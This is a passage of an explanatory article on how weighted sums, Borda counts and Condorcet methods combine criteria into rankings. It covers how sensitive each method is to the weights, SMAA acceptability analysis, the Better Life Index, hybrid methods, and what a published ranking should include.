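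Gao and colleagues also averaged each model's positions in the Kemeny rankings over all the questions in a test. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the human ranking, compared with 0.32 for a ranking by the share of correct answers. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, ranking by correct answers did slightly better (0.93 to 0.92). Averaging positions gives the same order as adding up Borda points, so this approach combines a Condorcet method within each question with a weighted sum across questions.

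## How can one tell whether a result depends on the method or the weights?

An analyst can usually find out by computing the result with both a weighted sum and a Condorcet method, then changing the weights until the winner changes. For a short list of options, this takes a few minutes with a spreadsheet.

### A checking procedure

1. Find any option that another option beats on every criterion, and rule it out as a winner.
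2. Compute the pairwise tally.
3. Look for a Condorcet winner.
4. Compute the weighted sum, using scores if they are comparable and Borda points if they are not.
5. Compare the two winners. If they differ, find the leads that cause the difference.
6. Vary the weights and note where each winner changes.

In the running example with equal weights, B beats C on every criterion, so C cannot win. A is the Condorcet winner, but B has the higher weighted sum, 7.6 to 7.0. The results differ because B leads A by three points on criteria 4 and 5. The agency has to decide whether a three-point lead on those criteria is worth three times as much as a one-point lead elsewhere. If it is, B should win, but if the scores are too rough to support that claim, A has the better case.

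An option that another beats on every criterion can be ruled out, but deleting it from the table can still change the result under some methods. Deleting it does not affect which option is the Condorcet winner. If y beats d on every criterion, every criterion that ranks x above y also ranks x above d, so any option that beats y also beats d. Deletion doesn't affect the result of a weighted sum on fixed scales either, but it can change the result of a Borda count. Without C, A beats B by 3 points to 2. In Fishburn's example with seven rankings, which Caperna (2018) also uses in training slides for the European Commission, a is above d in every ranking, yet deleting d reverses the order of the other three. Computing Borda or min-max totals with and without such options tests for this effect. If the winner changes, the result depends on the list of options as well as on the weights.

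### Regions of weights

Each method divides the set of possible weights into regions with one winner each. Under a weighted sum, a beats b when

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ > 0

where dᵢ is a's lead over b on criterion i. There is one such inequality for each rival, and together they mark out the region where a wins. The region is convex, which means that if a wins with two sets of weights, it also wins with any average of the two. The same is true of the weights that make a the Condorcet winner. There the inequalities require the criteria that favour a over each rival to have more than half the weight. Weights that produce a cycle form further regions, which different Condorcet methods divide differently.

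*The General Stability of Ranking* (Chen and Jagadish, 2026) gives the example of a committee that scores three job candidates on aptitude and experience. A has 97 and 95, B has 99 and 89, and C has 84 and 94. The order is A, B, C as long as the weight on aptitude is between 0.25 and 0.75. Above 0.75 B overtakes A, and below 0.25 C overtakes B.

A ranking that holds over only a tiny region of weights can still be stable in the ways that matter. In Chen and Jagadish's second example, with six candidates, the exact order holds only when the weight on aptitude is between 0.471 and 0.480. But just outside that range only two lower-placed candidates swap, and the same two candidates come first and second at every weight below 1. Chen and Jagadish therefore propose a measure that gives partial credit to similar rankings. The user chooses how to measure the distance d between rankings, and each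 region counts in proportion to e⁻ᵈ. A committee that will hire two people can set the distance to zero whenever the top two are the same.

For a weighted sum, the smallest weight change that alters the winner is easy to calculate. To close the winner's lead over a rival with the least change, the analyst moves weight from the criterion where the winner does best against that rival to the one where it does worst. In the running example, B leads A by 0.6 in total, by 3 points on criterion 4 and by −1 on criterion 1. Moving a weight of x from criterion 4 to criterion 1 lowers the lead by 4x, so they tie at x = 0.15. If a criterion runs out of weight, the analyst continues with the one where the winner has its next largest advantage. The analyst repeats this for every rival and keeps the smallest change.

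For the Borda count, the same calculation uses places instead of points, and B loses its lead after a shift in weight of only 0.067. Under a Condorcet method, A loses to B after a shift of 0.1. Few agencies could justify their weights to within 0.067, so B's Borda win is the least secure of the three results.

The Borda count is generally more sensitive to weights than some other methods. In *Weighted Committee Games*, Kurz, Mayer and Napel (2017) counted the distinct ways to weight three voters, treating two weightings as the same if, after relabelling the voters, both gave the same winner for every possible set of rankings. With three options, there are 4 distinct weightings under Copeland's method, 6 under plurality voting and 51 under the Borda count. With four options, there are 505 under the Borda count and still 4 under Copeland's method. Weights of 49, 49 and 1 give the same Copeland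 winners as equal weights, because any two voters still outvote the third.

These counts cover every possible profile. A single table has far fewer boundaries, and the running example has one for each method. Kurz and colleagues also examined a real change of weights, the 2016 reform of voting rights on the 24-member Executive Board of the International Monetary Fund. Across all possible rankings of three candidates for managing director, the old and new weights gave different winners in about 5% of cases, while Copeland's method and plurality voting differed in almost 15%. On that measure the method mattered about three times as much as the reform. However, the calculation treats all rankings as equally likely, and directors often agree on a favourite.

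### The share of weightings that favour each option

In *SMAA*, Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998) designed stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis for groups in which nobody will state any weights. The analyst draws many sets of weights at random, finds the winner for each, and reports the share of draws that each option wins, called its acceptability index. The average of the weights that make an option win is its central weight vector. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) explains that this reverses the usual analysis, because it starts from an option and finds the weights that would justify choosing it. When the scores are uncertain, the analyst draws those at random too. An option's confidence factor is the probability that it comes first with its own central weights.

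The running example does not need simulation. Imagine cutting a stick of length 1 at four random points and using the lengths of the five pieces, from left to right, as the weights of criteria 1 to 5. This makes all weightings equally likely. The total weight of criteria 1 to 3, W, is then the position of the third cut. W is below x if at least three of the four cuts fall below x. The probability of exactly three is 4x³(1 − x) and the probability of all four is x⁴, so

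P(W ≤ x) = 4x³ − 3x⁴

A is the Condorcet winner when W is above 1/2, which is true of 68.75% of weightings. It wins the Borda count when W is above 2/3, which is true of 40.7%. The two methods therefore disagree in 28% of weightings.

| Method | A wins when W is above | Share of weightings A wins | Average W when A wins | Average W when B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | 1/2 | 68.75% | 0.71 | 0.36 |
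| Borda count | 2/3 | 40.7% | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Weighted sum of scores | 3/4 | 26.2% | 0.84 | 0.51 |

An option that comes first under many weightings can come last under many others. Under a Condorcet method, A comes last under every weighting it does not win, while B is always first or second. *SMAA-2* (Lahdelma and Salminen, 2001) extended the analysis to report how often each option takes each place, partly to help groups find good compromises that rarely come first.

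These shares depend on what "equally likely" means, and they are not probabilities that an option is best. Three of the five criteria have the same ranking, which gives A an advantage before anyone has judged which criteria matter. If instead every value of W from 0 to 1 were equally likely, A would win 50% of the time under a Condorcet method, 33% under the Borda count and 25% under the weighted sum. For the three job candidates, the order A, B, C has a share of 50% if all weights that sum to 1 are equally likely, and 59% if all directions in the space of weights are equally likely, which is how Chen and Jagadish sample them.

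The analyst can replace equal likelihood with any other probability distribution, as *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) describes, or exclude weightings that contradict what the decision maker has said. Suppose again that the agency ranks the criteria 4, 1, 2, 3, 5 by importance, and that all weightings with this order are equally likely. A is then the Condorcet winner in 58% of them, wins the Borda count in 2%, and never has the highest weighted sum. The agency no longer needs more precise weights to choose between A and B under either weighted sum, but it still has to decide whether to use a Condorcet method.

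Simulating the value of scores needs more care than simulating weights. A simple approach draws random numbers, sorts them, and assigns them in order to the scores that occur in the table. Dias and Vetschera, in *On generating utility functions in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, show that this method is biased. In one of their examples, the 12 scores run from 0 to 100 but most are below 50, so a score of 50 gets an average value of about 0.82 out of 1. They recommend fixing the value near the middle of the scale first, then the middle of each half, and so on.

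### How high can each country go?

The OECD's Better Life Index shows how far weights alone can move a ranking. It scores 36 countries on 11 aspects of life, and website visitors can weight each aspect from 0 to 5. *Rank-optimal weighting* (Lorenz, Brauer and Lorenz, 2016) computes the weights that rank each country as high as possible. For a given country, its program assigns each rival a variable that is 1 if the country scores at least as well as that rival and 0 otherwise, then finds the weights that maximize the sum of these variables. If several weightings give the same best rank, the program picks the one with the largest lead over the next country.

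In the 2014 data, 19 of the 36 countries could come first. In the 2013 data, 17 could.

| Country, 2014 | Rank with equal weights | Best possible rank | Weights that achieve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 12 | 1 | safety 5; education 3; income, environment and work-life balance 2 each; jobs 1 |
| Poland | 26 | 1 | safety 4; education 2 |
| Spain | 21 | 1 | health 5; work-life balance 4 |
| Mexico | 35 | 7 | life satisfaction only |

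Germany's lead with its best weights is only 0.01 on a ten-point scale, so it would lose first place if the weights changed slightly. Most countries need extreme weights to reach their best rank, and on average only about three of the 11 aspects have any weight. The figure of 19 is therefore a poor guide to how much the ranking would vary among people who care about all 11. Lorenz and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum weight for every aspect. They also mention looking for the weights closest to equal that give a country its best rank, which would show the smallest change from equal weights needed.

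A country's best possible rank also shows how much changing the weights could help it. Chile ranked 31st under equal weights and could rise at most ten places, to 21st, under any other weights, because it was relatively weak on every aspect.

### Hybrid methods

Some methods combine the two approaches. In 1958, Duncan Black proposed choosing the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. On longer lists, Nanson's method repeats the step described earlier, removing every option whose Borda total is average or below and recalculating the totals for the rest.

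Black's and Nanson's methods both always choose the Condorcet winner if there is one, so both choose A in the running example, but they can disagree when there is a cycle. In the Oakland school board race, Black's method elects Resnick, who had slightly more Borda points than Hutchinson. Nanson's method removes Manigo and then elects Hutchinson, who beats Resnick by 299 votes.

Nanson's and Black's methods are both Condorcet methods, so merging two groups of criteria can overturn a winner that the groups share, and with four or more options a favourable new criterion can do harm. On longer lists, moving the winner up on one criterion can make it lose under Nanson's method. Black's method can be sensitive to weights when there is a cycle. Kurz and colleagues give an example with three voters who rank the options c, a, b; a, b, c; and b, c, a. Black's method chooses c with weights of 6, 4 and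 3, and it chooses a with weights of 4, 4 and 2, although the same option wins each pairwise majority.

Herrero and Villar's *The Borda-Condorcet Social Evaluation Function* combines the two approaches through repeated pairwise comparisons. At each step, a rival to the current option and a criterion are drawn at random, and whichever of the two options the criterion prefers is the current option for the next step. An option's score is the share of time it is the current option in the long run, so beating a strong rival earns more than beating a weak one. A 2021 version, *Group decisions from individual rankings*, presents these shares as a measure of how far apart the options are, which a Condorcet method does not normally provide.

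In the running example with equal weights, B holds the floor 46% of the time, A 43% and C 11%. A overtakes B when W is above 0.618, which is between the thresholds for the Condorcet winner and the Borda count. Herrero and Villar show that this method may not choose the Condorcet winner, and that an option can win in two groups but lose when they merge, so the compromise gives up the main guarantee of each side. With a hybrid, the result still depends on the method, and there is another threshold to justify.

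### What to publish, and when to choose

A published ranking should include the original scores or rankings, the scales, the treatment of ties and missing data, the weights, and the reasons for choosing the weights and the method, so that readers can repeat the checks. It should also give the result under the other kind of method and the smallest weight change that would alter the winner. Where the ranking is sensitive, da Silva Vieira and colleagues advise publishing the separate indicators beside the total and asking whether a single total is justified.

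The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) ranks 135 countries on AI policy, the work of civil society and wider conditions such as the rule of law. It publishes its data and scoring script, and its auditors recalculated the ranking in 47 ways, varying the normalisation, the weights and the method. The index lists a range of ranks beside each country's position. Norway is first with a range of 1 to 1, while China is 42nd with a range of 40 to 72 and South Africa is 77th with a range of 48 to 79.

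The ranges cover less than the audit did. They come from 15 weighted sums, with each country's highest and lowest rank left out, and they exclude Copeland's method and the geometric mean, which changed the ranking most. The index's stated reason is that the ranges should stay close to its assumptions, but a reader who wants to know whether the method matters would need the wider ranges too. Copeland's method probably has a large effect partly because AI policy has a weight of 0.6, which is enough under that method to decide every comparison in which two countries differ on it.

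Publishing the method and the reasons for it cannot show whether someone chose it because of its result. In the running example, a supporter of A could argue sincerely for a Condorcet method and a supporter of B for a weighted sum, and their published reasons would look the same whether they chose before or after seeing the scores. With the Better Life Index, an analyst could find weights that put any one of 19 countries first. A committee should write down the method, the weights, the scales and the rule for ties before the scores arrive. If the scores are already known, it can keep the rules from an earlier round or ask someone with no stake in the outcome to set them. The current weights of the responsible AI index are based on those of its first edition, which left less room to adjust them to the new results.

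The committee runs the checks afterwards to report how secure the result is. If they reveal a mistake, such as a scale that runs the wrong way, the committee should correct it and publish both results. If they show only that another reasonable method would choose a different winner, the committee should keep its original method and report the disagreement.
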